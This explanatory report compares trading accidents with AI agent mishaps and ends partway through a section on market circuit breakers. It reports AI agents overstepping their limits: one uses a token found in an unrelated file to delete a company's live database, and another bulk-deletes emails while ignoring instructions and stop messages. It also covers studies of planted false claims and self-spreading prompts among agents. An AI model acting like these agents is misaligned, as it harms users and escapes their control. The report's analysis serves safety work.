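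The trader was able to override the other limits. A pop-up window listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of financial firms, reports that 65 concerned hard limits and the rest were soft warnings. The most useful warning, about the basket's total value, was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing price data, it showed only that the system couldn't find the total. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading them all. A final window showed the correct value of what remained of the basket, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

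Selling began at 8:56. The algorithm spread each order over the day, which probably limited the damage more than any warning did. The trader cancelled the basket at 9:10. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received but 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within the first five minutes of selling. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

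Three teams might have noticed the error sooner. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave. The team covering for it received 284 alerts about very large orders and didn't pass them on, even though its members were phoning trading desks and checking the news to find out why the market had fallen. A third team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket and followed up four hours later. The trader discovered the mistake while checking a colleague's work in another system.

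### Why the warnings failed and the limits partly worked

Both cases produced many automatic warnings, but none led anyone to stop the orders. Some were hard to notice or understand, but better design would not have solved the whole problem. Citigroup's final window showed a single number, which was correct and absurdly large, and the trader still approved the orders. Habit may partly explain this. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader said that the warning window often appeared because of problems with market data. Citigroup's internal auditors also found in 2020 that managers of its share-trading business in the region didn't monitor how often traders overrode soft warnings.

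The hard limits and automatic suspensions at Citigroup worked without anyone noticing them. They stopped or interrupted more than 90% of the basket by value, although many of the suspended orders had already sold some shares. The two cases show that a warning is a poor last defence when a program acts faster than people can investigate. Two cases can't show how often warnings work, because regulators rarely investigate when someone heeds a warning.

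A hard limit also has to measure the right quantity. Knight's child orders were tiny and most of Citigroup's stock orders were under $2 billion, but both totals were very large. Both firms already had a suitable kind of control elsewhere. Knight automatically shut down certain strategies in one trading group when they passed profit and loss limits, and Citigroup had its basket limit in New York.

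Limits can fail silently too. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off some checks in its router because another system already made them. A bug also disabled the router's check for repeated orders, and nobody noticed for four months. That May, the router began sending about 600 orders a second for one stock. No alert went off, because the alert depended on the disabled check, but an exchange spotted the problem. Like Knight's router, Citigroup's kept generating child orders, and it had produced 1,066,493 by the time staff stopped it.

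Firms also loosen limits that interfere with ordinary business. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after an order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. No one reviewed it again until after the accident on 2 May 2022, when the control suspended only eight orders.

Within two weeks of the accident, Citigroup returned that threshold to 5%, lowered the limit for each stock to $250 million and set a hard limit of $4 billion per basket in London. The basket limit would stop another $444 billion order, but it is still 69 times what the trader meant to sell. A limit has to allow the largest genuine order, so a person still has to catch mistakes smaller than that.

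## What happens when an AI agent errs with real permissions?

Citigroup's systems compared the size of each order with a limit, but when an AI agent sends a command to a cloud host or an email service, the platform often checks only whether the sender has permission to send it.

When the agent's language model calls a tool that acts on a platform, the agent's program sends the command to the platform's API along with an access token. If the token is valid and permits the command, the platform carries it out.

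An agent's task appears only in the text that the model processes, so the platform can't check whether a command fits the task. Suppose a company asks an agent to correct the spelling on one web page and gives it a token that allows it to edit or delete the whole site. A mistake could then remove every page. If the agent can also search the company's computers, it may find more tokens, and each one adds to the damage it could do.

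An instruction such as "ask before deleting anything" makes an accident less likely but doesn't reduce the worst possible damage, because the model may not follow it.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Crane, described how an agent deleted the company's live database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was part of Cursor, an AI code editor, and used Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model at the time. PocketOS kept its data with the cloud host Railway.

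1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them.
2. It ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
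4. It sent Railway's API a single command, volumeDelete, with the ID of a volume that held the live database. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

Crane says this took nine seconds. The mistake didn't spread or repeat, so its reproduction number was 0. A limit on the number of commands would not have helped, because a single command was able to do all the harm.

Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. When people arrived to collect rental cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

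### Who was to blame?

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and thought Railway's failures were arguably worse. Cursor's documentation describes guardrails that can block commands that could destroy live systems, but they didn't block this one. Railway let a program delete live data with a single command and no confirmation, stored the backups with the original data and, according to Crane, gave every token full permissions.

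Railway replied in a blog post by its employee Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which explained that the API treated the command like any other with a valid token. People who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim about tokens. Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment, and PocketOS had used the broadest kind. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

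Both men are partly right. Narrower tokens existed, but of the kinds Abdelwahab lists, only a system for third-party apps restricts a program to one type of operation, such as managing web addresses. PocketOS presumably needed its token for the live site, so a token limited to the live environment might still have let the agent delete the live database.

Cursor's account of the incident is missing. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic after the recovery (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*). Leib (2026) had asked both companies for comment for the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

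Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it produced what he called a confession. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and that it had broken every principle it was given. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation. The agent's explanation is plausible, but it isn't a record of what led to the command.

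The rule quoted in the confession prohibits destructive "git commands", which are commands to a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a volume through Railway's API isn't a git command, so the agent didn't break that rule as written. Crane says his project had safety rules of its own, but he doesn't quote them.

### When did it happen, and was anything lost for good?

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane's post appeared on Saturday 25 April and refers to the previous afternoon. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) mistakenly gives the date as "Friday, April 25", probably by combining the weekday of the deletion with the date of the post.

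When Crane wrote the post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered it. According to Leib, both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes once the two were in touch, but by then PocketOS had been without its recent data for about two days. It isn't clear why contact took so long. In his first post, Crane said he had alerted Cooper within ten minutes, quoted a reply from him, and complained that he had not responded publicly. But Crane said afterwards that Cooper had stepped in "the moment he found out".

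The two sides also describe the backups differently. Crane wrote that the command had erased them. Abdelwahab says it made them look unavailable on Railway's website, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. These accounts are compatible if Railway could restore the data but PocketOS couldn't. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used.

Some reports still describe a permanent loss. Jacobs writes in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that three months of data were gone for good. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated database entry, lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. Both match what Crane believed on Saturday, but by the end of his 30 hours, his customers were working again from the old backup.

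Railway says PocketOS has all its data back, and Crane has confirmed the recovery. The harm was therefore limited to a chaotic weekend for the rental companies and many hours of work, some of it probably spent merging the recovered data with bookings made in the meantime.

### The OpenClaw emails

At PocketOS nobody had time to intervene. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, saw her agent's mistake as it happened and still couldn't stop it from her phone. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend.)

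In February 2026 Yue was using OpenClaw, an AI agent that ran on her Mac mini, to sort her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but when she connected her main inbox, the agent deleted more than 200 emails without asking.

Yue attributes the error to context compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, the agent's program replaces the older parts with a summary. Yue believes that the summary left out her instruction to wait, so the model continued a conversation about which emails to delete without it. News summaries can lose important qualifications in the same way, as when CNBC's banner about the tariff pause left out the presenters'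 doubts.

This would also explain why the test didn't reveal the problem. If the window holds 200,000 tokens and an average email takes up 500, the window fills after about 400 emails. An agent that sorts a test inbox of 50 emails in a fresh conversation each day will never reach that limit, even after a year of perfect results.

Yue wasn't certain of the cause. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something.

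As the emails disappeared, Yue typed "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", according to HackerNoon. None of these messages worked, so she ran to the computer and ended the agent's processes.

A stop message sent by chat is only more text for the model. If the program holds new messages until the current job is finished, the model receives it too late. Even if the message arrives in time, the model may not stop. Crane describes an earlier case where a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. Ending the process works regardless of what the model outputs, because no program is left to carry out its requests. Yue could end the process only because the computer was close by.

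It isn't clear whether she got the emails back. HackerNoon writes that the agent "bulk-trashed" them. If it moved them to a trash folder, she could probably have restored them. Press accounts go further than the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, which states only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails.

### One corrupted value and a $50,000 bill

An agent can also do expensive damage by repeating an action that costs little each time. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security business, Mandiant, includes one such case, though the report is mostly about attacks. Churchill, who runs AI agents himself, gives the fullest retelling in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), based on press coverage of the report.

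Mandiant describes an unnamed global financial services company that used an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. The agent could read and change the company's billing databases. One record contained a corrupted null value, a marker that normally means a field is empty. The tool meant to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct it. It made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions, with no attacker involved.

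The totals imply these averages:

- at least 4 calls a second, close to the rate at which Tay posted
- about $3.30 a call
- at least $830 a minute

If the charges were for a language model, $3.30 is a lot for one call. The agent may have sent the model the whole conversation each time while the conversation kept growing, as in the unlimited loops that Hou and colleagues found. The speed also suggests that many calls ran at the same time, because a large model usually needs more than a quarter of a second to answer. Neither the growing conversation nor the simultaneous calls have been established.

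A person watching the bill might not have noticed in time, because cloud charges can take about a day to appear, according to Wiggers in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. At $50,000 an hour, a day's delay would have cost $1.2 million. Wiggers describes a slower case from May 2026, in which an agent rented $6,531 of oversized cloud infrastructure in 24 hours, or about $270 an hour, in connection with DN42, a hobby network for experimenting with internet routing.

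Churchill argues that the company needed a spending limit that halts the agent, and that the agent should have stopped and asked for help when the tool failed. He also thinks the agent should have been allowed only to propose corrections. A spending limit would have reduced the bill, but the agent could still have disrupted transactions before reaching it. Churchill doesn't say how the company stopped the agent or whether it had to pay the full bill.

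### AI Village's thank-you emails

In December 2025, an agent's mistake affected strangers. AI Village is a public experiment by the nonprofit Sage in which AI agents with their own computers and email accounts work towards goals set by the organisers. That month's goal was to do random acts of kindness. An agent using Claude Opus 4.5 found the addresses of several well-known programmers and emailed them long thank-you messages on Christmas Day. One of them, Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, was furious and said so publicly.

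Anyone can email any address they can find, and the recipient has no say until the message arrives. AI Village's agents had already sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks that autumn, many with factual errors. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so most of the emails presumably reached nobody. After the complaints in December, the organisers told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

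Whether this counts as an error depends on the instructions. The organisers wanted kind acts and hadn't ruled out emails to strangers. The agent's message was polite, and a single thank-you note from a person would hardly have annoyed anyone. The recipients objected largely because a program had emailed them without anyone deciding that it should.

### How the four cases compare

| Case | Agent's error | What made it worse | What stopped it | What could be undone |
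|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deleted a volume to fix a login problem | A token with access to the whole account, and immediate deletion | Nothing, since one command did all the damage | Railway recovered the data after about two days |
| OpenClaw | Deleted emails without approval | Permission to delete in bulk, and no working way to stop it remotely | Yue ended the processes on her computer | Unclear |
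| Accounting agent | Kept retrying after a tool failed | Paid calls with no effective limit, and write access to billing databases | Not public | Unclear |
| AI Village | Sent unwanted emails to strangers | Open access to anyone's inbox | New instructions from the organisers | Nothing, once people had read the emails |

Different limits would have helped in each case. A cap on actions per minute could have saved many of Yue's emails and most of the $50,000, but would not have helped PocketOS. Delayed deletion would have protected PocketOS and perhaps Yue, but not the people who received AI Village's emails.

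### Why incident reports don't give a failure rate

There are many more cases like these. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from a company that sells data security, counts 188 in which an agent caused damage without an attacker. Its clearest pattern is coding agents deleting things nobody had told them to delete. It's tempting to treat such a count as a measure of how often agents fail, but the number of reported cases depends on three things:

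reported cases = number of agent runs × failure rate × share of failures reported

Only the number of reports, 188, is known. If they came from a billion runs and people reported one failure in 100, agents failed about once in 53,000 runs. If they came from 100 million runs and people reported one failure in 10,000, agents failed about once in 53 runs. Both pairs of assumptions are invented, and nobody has the data to choose between them. For the same reason, a rise in reports could mean that agents have become less reliable, that more people use them or that journalists have become more interested.

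Some types of failure are also more likely to be reported than others. People notice when a database disappears, and Crane's post about losing his drew more than 6.8 million views. If an agent deletes a file and a programmer restores it a minute later, probably no one else hears about it. Cyera's count includes only 23 cases of hidden damage, such as invented records or fake test results, perhaps more because such damage is hard to notice than because it is rare. Companies also have reasons to keep failures quiet, and the accounting case became public only with the company's name withheld.

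The people who report an incident usually have a stake in it. Crane wrote while his customers were in trouble, before he knew the data could be recovered, and he had already contacted lawyers. Abdelwahab used part of his reply to recommend Railway's own AI tools. Their accounts are still valuable and agree on the most important facts, including the exact command. But if Railway had recovered the data on Friday evening, Crane might never have written his post, and PocketOS might not be in any incident database.

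Several reports of an incident may also come from one witness. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026), ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* and TechBriefly's article all rely on what Yue posted. The three articles therefore give little more assurance than one. A database that collects press reports can also preserve an early mistake long after someone has corrected it.

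Platforms are better placed to measure failure rates because they also record the commands that cause no trouble. For example, customers can now undo deletions made through Railway's API, so the company could calculate what share of deletions they reverse. That share would be only a rough measure of mistakes, because customers would reverse some deletions after changing their minds and would not notice some mistakes for more than 48 hours.

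## Do errors spread when many AI agents share a platform?

PocketOS's agent did its damage alone, but when AI agents share a platform, one agent's output can become another's input, and the second agent may treat a mistake in it as fact. Suppose an agent finds an outdated notice and tells other agents that the company's sales data has moved. A second agent writes a program that reads data from the wrong place, and a third writes a report on the results. The third agent never saw the notice, so it is less likely to notice the mistake than the first was.

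Whether such errors spread depends on how many agents read each message and how likely each reader is to adopt and repeat a false claim. Together, these determine the reproduction number, R. Laboratory experiments mostly measure that likelihood, while the platform largely determines the number of readers.

### Errors planted in small teams

*From Spark to Fire* models the spread of a false claim with two probabilities. In each round, an agent that holds the claim has a chance β of convincing each agent that reads its output, and a chance δ of dropping the claim itself. The claim spreads at first if

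β × ρ(A) > δ

A is a table of which agents read which others, and its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how densely they are connected. ρ(A) is 4 for five agents that all read each other and 0 for a one-way chain. R is the left side divided by the right.

To estimate β and δ, the researchers gave one of five agents a random codeword and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds. When all five read each other, β was 0.37 and δ was 0.025. That makes R about 59, although only four other agents could pick up the codeword. In the one-way chain, R was 0, yet the codeword reached about 92% of the agents because each one passed it to the next. R poorly predicts spread in groups this small, since an error can reach four other agents without multiplying.

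A second experiment came closer to a real accident. The researchers used six popular toolkits to build teams of three or four agents with roles such as planner, programmer and reviewer. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a moved data source into the first agent's standing instructions. With five of the toolkits, every agent in every run repeated the notice or relied on it. With the sixth, LangChain, 89.2% did. Where the agents shared one conversation, the error took at most three steps to spread.

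The reviewers didn't stop the error, but they may have had no way to recognise it. The editor who checked Quakebot's earthquake story similarly had only the faulty alert to compare it against.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two of the toolkits, workers communicate only through a manager. An error planted with the manager infected 100% of the team, while one planted with a worker infected 15.9% in one toolkit and 9.7% in the other.

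How an error was presented also affected how often it spread. In simulated attacks, the researchers inserted a false claim as an ordinary message instead of an instruction. When they stated the claim plainly, it ended up in the team's finished work in at most 12% of runs for every combination of toolkit and task except one, where the figure was 46.7%. When they presented such a claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, the attack succeeded in 77% to 100% of runs with five toolkits and in 32% to 52% with the sixth, CrewAI.

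The agents ignored most unsupported claims but trusted text that seemed to come from someone in charge. An honest mistake can carry the same authority. For example, an outdated notice may once have been real company policy.

### Checking claims between agents

The same researchers built a program that checks each message between agents before delivering it. The program splits the message into individual claims and compares each with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that agree with the record and sends back any that contradict it to be rewritten. In its strictest mode, it also checks every new claim against outside evidence.

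In tests against the simulated attacks, the strict mode kept the error out of the finished work in about 94% of runs, and the fastest mode did so in about 89%. Asking each agent to review its own message before sending it kept the error out in only 32% of runs. An existing safety filter kept it out in 79%, but mostly by preventing the team from finishing, and only 11% of its runs produced finished work without the error.

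The strict mode's success rate was lower than average in some cases, falling to 45% for one combination of task and attack with the toolkit LangGraph. Strict checking also used about 56,000 tokens per safely completed task, more than four times as many as self-review.

In the most informative test, the program could still detect errors but could no longer block messages. The program then kept the error out in 3% of runs, hardly better than the 2% with no defence. Knight Capital's 97 warning emails failed in much the same way, because sending them triggered no action.

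### Ideas designed to spread

*From Spark to Fire* doesn't name the language model behind its agents, which is a serious gap because some models are far more easily persuaded than others. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared several models in *Mind Viruses*, a study of texts that get an agent to adopt an idea and pass it on. These texts were deliberately designed to spread. A language model drafted them, the researchers tested how well they spread, and the model revised the best ones over many rounds.

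In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project. The researchers gave one agent, which could only send messages, an idea to promote, ranging from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. In one team running on Claude Haiku 4.5, many of the other agents took up the whale idea and began writing code to translate whale calls. AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Few agents adopted an idea when the first agent could message only one other, which then had to pass it on to the rest.

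The second experiment tested longer chains of meetings. Two agents exchanged messages for ten turns each, and then an agent that had picked up the idea met a new agent. The researchers erased the conversation after each meeting, so the idea survived only if the agent had saved it in a file. Some of the texts told agents to do something, such as create a file advertising a cryptocurrency or delete a user's files. Four of these texts were still spreading after 20 meetings in a row.

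Agents that caught one of these texts from another agent passed it on in about half of their own meetings. At that rate, R exceeds 1 once each agent meets more than two others. The model again made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the researchers put the text in its instructions, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped the spread almost completely. The researchers then tried more than 150 new texts on Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that had the warning, and none spread past the first recipient.

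That defence probably wouldn't stop ordinary mistakes. The warning is to be suspicious of anything that includes a request to pass it on, and a wrong address for a data file includes no such request. Agents share the address because their colleagues need it for their work. But an agent with no use for the address has no reason to repeat it, so an ordinary mistake may be less likely than a mind virus to reach agents outside the team.

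Ideas also changed as agents retold them. After several meetings, a claim that AI agents depend on American technology had turned into a remark about the type of processor and operating system they ran on. The texts that survived best contained instructions to copy them word for word. A platform's repost button makes exact copies automatically, so it could preserve an error that would have been lost in retelling.

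### Does it matter whether an agent has to fetch the text?

Some platforms push text to an agent by inserting it into its language model's input. Others require the agent to pull text in by opening a message, file or feed. If pulling protects agents from errors, platforms could use it to limit how far errors spread without having to judge what is true.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this. In the standard version of their chain, a message appeared in the agent's input at the start of its next turn. In another version, the agent received only a notice of the message and had to call a tool to read it. They plotted the result but didn't mention it when discussing what slows the spread. That discussion focuses on the warning, having other work to do, and distrust of social media. They would presumably have mentioned fetching messages if it had worked nearly as well as the warning.

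Their data on saved files allow a second comparison, between SOUL.md, which the agent's software loaded into the instructions at the start of every session, and other files, which the agent had to open itself.

| Where the agent saved the idea | Share of agents | Passed it on | Failed to pass it on properly | Other agent rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, loaded automatically | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
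| Another file, opened only by choice | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the gap comes from agents that never properly raised the idea, often because they didn't open the file or ignored what they found there. Among the agents that did raise it, the success rates were closer, at about 71% and 55%. An error in text that loads automatically seems to last longer mainly because the agent keeps seeing it. The comparison isn't a clean test, though, because the agents chose where to save the idea, and those that chose another file may have been less convinced from the start.

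### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, is a pull platform because agents have to fetch its feed. The largest study of it, *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days.

They found few signs of conversation. In 85.6% of the threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. Counting each direction separately, there were 1.15 million pairs in which one agent had responded to another, and only 3.3% of these were mutual. They compared this with 22% to 60% on human platforms, but the 22% refers to mutual follows on Twitter, not replies.

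The flat threads fit the earlier estimates that each comment on Moltbook drew far less than one reply on average. The true share is probably somewhat lower than 85.6%, because the site's API made it hard to collect deeply nested comments. Even so, R for replies was clearly well below 1, and two agents were unlikely to get stuck answering each other.

An error can pass from one agent to a second and on to a third without any agent replying, so R for errors was not necessarily low too. In LangChain's one-way team, the error reached 89.2% of agents even though none of them ever replied to the one before it.

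Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for spread that doesn't depend on replies. They searched Moltbook posts up to 18 March 2026 for texts containing requests that agents pass them on, and found about 2,000 attempts by some 400 authors. One was a request that agents post in a certain community and append the same invitation to all their future posts. Some agents did so, but seven accounts with closely matching schedules wrote most of the posts. When those accounts stopped, the others soon stopped too, so R was below 1. The most successful attempt, a mock religion called Crustafarianism, continued only briefly after its main promoter stopped, and people may have helped to spread it.

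### Scheduled check-ins and a crowded feed

The agents' habits on Moltbook may come more from the site's design than from their own judgement. Most ran on OpenClaw, the software that deleted Summer Yue's emails. By default, it wakes an agent every 30 minutes to carry out a checklist. For Moltbook, the agent downloads a file called heartbeat.md from the site and follows it step by step. It looks at the feed, may comment or post, and then stops until the next check-in.

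On average, about 680 new posts appeared every half hour. An agent that commented on a post would therefore find hundreds of newer ones at its next visit, and according to Zerhoudi and colleagues it had no lasting memory to help it return to the old thread. A delay alone wouldn't reduce R, because late replies still count, but a delay combined with a constantly changing feed would. Schedules can't explain everything, because the most active accounts usually acted again within four minutes, and many within one.

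Changes to the agents' instructions provide better evidence, and Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six during the 40 days. Hard limits changed the agents' behaviour immediately, but agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. If Moltbook added a step telling agents to answer every reply to their comments, R for replies could rise towards 1 overnight, much as it did when a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer every message.

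The checklist could also spread an error without any agent reading another's posts. Every agent that follows it fetches the same file from the same server, so a mistake in heartbeat.md could reach all of them within half an hour, even if R were 0. After a redesign of the file on 1 March, daily posts fell by half.

### How closely do the experiments resemble real platforms?

The small teams resemble the way some companies use AI agents, where each agent has a role, needs the others' output and receives it automatically. Errors placed in trusted instructions would probably spread to nearly every agent there too, although a real team might have records or tests that expose a false claim. The percentages are less transferable because they come from short tasks with planted errors.

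The experiments are much less like an open social network. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to get closer to one by building a private copy of Moltbook and filling it with posts by other agents. A fresh agent sometimes adopted an idea from a post, but its own post then stated the idea too weakly for a second agent to adopt it. They found no purely written text that spread further, even after many rounds of revision. The agents were more suspicious of social media posts than of direct messages, and the other posts distracted them.

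Agents can influence each other outside experiments too. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a 2026 case of serious misconduct in which agents cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. He says it isn't yet clear how strong the peers' influence was.

A small laboratory test can also miss a risk that matters on a large platform. If 1,000 agents read each post and each has a 0.2% chance of repeating a false claim, R is 2. In an experiment with only 20 of these agents, there is a 96% chance that none would repeat it. The search of Moltbook's posts covered far more readers, but it was limited to texts with instructions for agents to spread them, so it would have missed an ordinary factual mistake that many agents happened to repeat.

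## Do circuit breakers stop cascades in markets?

Stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index of US shares lost 22.6% in a day. Their experience since then can show how a remedy performs on a large platform over many years, which laboratory tests can't.

The table lists the main US rules. The market-wide thresholds appear in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an SEC guide for investors, and the price bands appear in the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). The futures limit took effect in October 2020.

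| Kind | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. | All US shares and share options stop trading for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 20% at any time of day | Trading stops until the next day |
| Price band, large companies and busy funds | The price moves 5% from its recent average | Nobody can trade beyond the band, and a five-minute pause may follow |
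| Price band, most other shares | The price moves 10% from its recent average | The same |
| Overnight limit on the E-mini | The price moves 7% | Nobody can trade beyond the limit |

(The bands are wider for shares priced at $3 or less, and for some shares in the last 25 minutes of the day.)

Futures exchanges also use very short pauses, such as the one that stopped the E-mini for five seconds in 2010.

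### How a price band works

The rule for single stocks is called limit up-limit down, or LULD. It compares the current price with a reference price, which is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes:

price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

For a large company's shares with a reference price of $25, the band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. If a faulty program starts selling these shares, this happens:

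1. The program uses up the offers to buy until the lowest price anyone is asking is $23.75. No trade can take place below that.
2. A 15-second countdown begins. If buyers take the shares on offer at $23.75, or the seller cancels, trading continues.
3. Otherwise trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. An auction then matches the waiting orders at a single price.

Most countdowns end without a pause. In 2025 there were 97,195 countdowns and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses per trading day. The committee breaks these down by type of security, time of day and volatility, but not by cause, so nobody can tell from its figures how many pauses interrupted a mistake.

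The band moves with the stock's five-minute average price, so a gradual fall can continue without reaching it. A stock that falls by 1% a minute for 20 minutes loses 18% of its value without reaching its lower band. A faulty program can therefore do a lot of damage without triggering the rule if it trades slowly enough.

### Why a pause might help

Exchanges adopted the first market-wide halts to give traders more information and a better chance to assess it, according to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*. A pause also gives buyers time to arrive. Suppose a program sells 300 shares a second for one minute, while buyers order only 100 a second at about the current price. The buyers take 6,000 of the 18,000 shares, and the other 12,000 push the price down. If buyers kept ordering at the same rate during a five-minute pause, they would order 30,000 shares, more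 than enough to take the remaining 12,000.

With more buyers waiting, each sale also moves the price less and sets off fewer stop-loss orders, so the reproduction number, R, falls. But if the program keeps sending orders throughout the pause, another 90,000 shares will be waiting to be sold when trading resumes. A pause therefore works best against a short burst of selling.

To stop a cascade, a trading halt has to last long enough for someone to find the error. When Nasdaq halted United Airlines' shares in 2008 over a six-year-old bankruptcy story, Bloomberg reported the company's denial nine minutes later. A five-minute pause would have ended before that report.

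### 24 August 2015

US shares opened sharply lower on 24 August 2015, amid fears of a slowdown in China. In a study of that morning published in December, SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 securities, an average of 2.7 each. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded products, mainly funds that hold a basket of shares and themselves trade like a share. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that 327 such products were affected. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate that they accounted for about 85% of the day's pauses.

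Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but they can do this only if they know what those shares are worth. On August 24, safeguards meant to prevent a crash kept nearly half of the funds' underlying shares from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Fund prices then fell rapidly and set off trading pauses.

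Missing share prices make a fund's value uncertain. If a fund holds equal amounts of 100 shares, and 50 of them haven't opened and could open anywhere from unchanged to 10% lower, its value is uncertain by up to 5%. A trader who would usually buy the fund at a discount of a tenth of a percent now needs a discount of several percent to be safe.

The late openings don't explain all of the extreme volatility, because the SEC staff also found it in a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index, whose shares are listed on Nasdaq and not on the New York exchange.

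The pauses added to the confusion. Because price bands work in both directions, they also stopped funds that were recovering, according to WisdomTree's *ETFs reflecting on August 24 one year on*. WisdomTree sells such funds and had reason to blame the rules, but the SEC staff also found fault with them. Notes on an SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting from SIFMA, a securities industry trade group, indicate that professional traders often stayed out of the auctions meant to restart trading, which prolonged the cycle of pauses.

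Exchanges had also differed in when and how they responded, and they later agreed on more uniform procedures (*Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts*, Compliance Week, 2016). The study shows that hundreds of separate breakers, each reasonable by itself, can deprive traders of the prices they need to correct a fall, though it can't show what would have happened without any pauses.

### Why the prospect of a halt can cause selling

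Traders who know about a circuit breaker may try to sell before it stops them. This is called the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to pull the price towards it. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model of a market with and without a breaker. Their argument goes like this:

1. Investors adjust their holdings as news arrives. During a halt they can't, so shares are riskier to own.
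2. When the market nears the threshold, a halt becomes more likely, and some investors want to own fewer shares before it starts.
3. Other investors will take those shares only at a lower price.
4. The lower price brings the market closer to the threshold, which makes a halt more likely still and returns the argument to step 2.

The circuit breaker is part of this feedback loop. No trader in the model panics or makes a mistake, since selling early is a sensible response to the rule. In a 2017 draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang concluded that the market is more likely to reach the triggering price with a breaker than without one.

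The loop is strongest when the threshold is close to the market's ordinary movements and when the halt is long. The length matters because a five-second halt costs an investor little, while being unable to trade until the next day may cost a lot.

### China in 2016 and the United States in 1997

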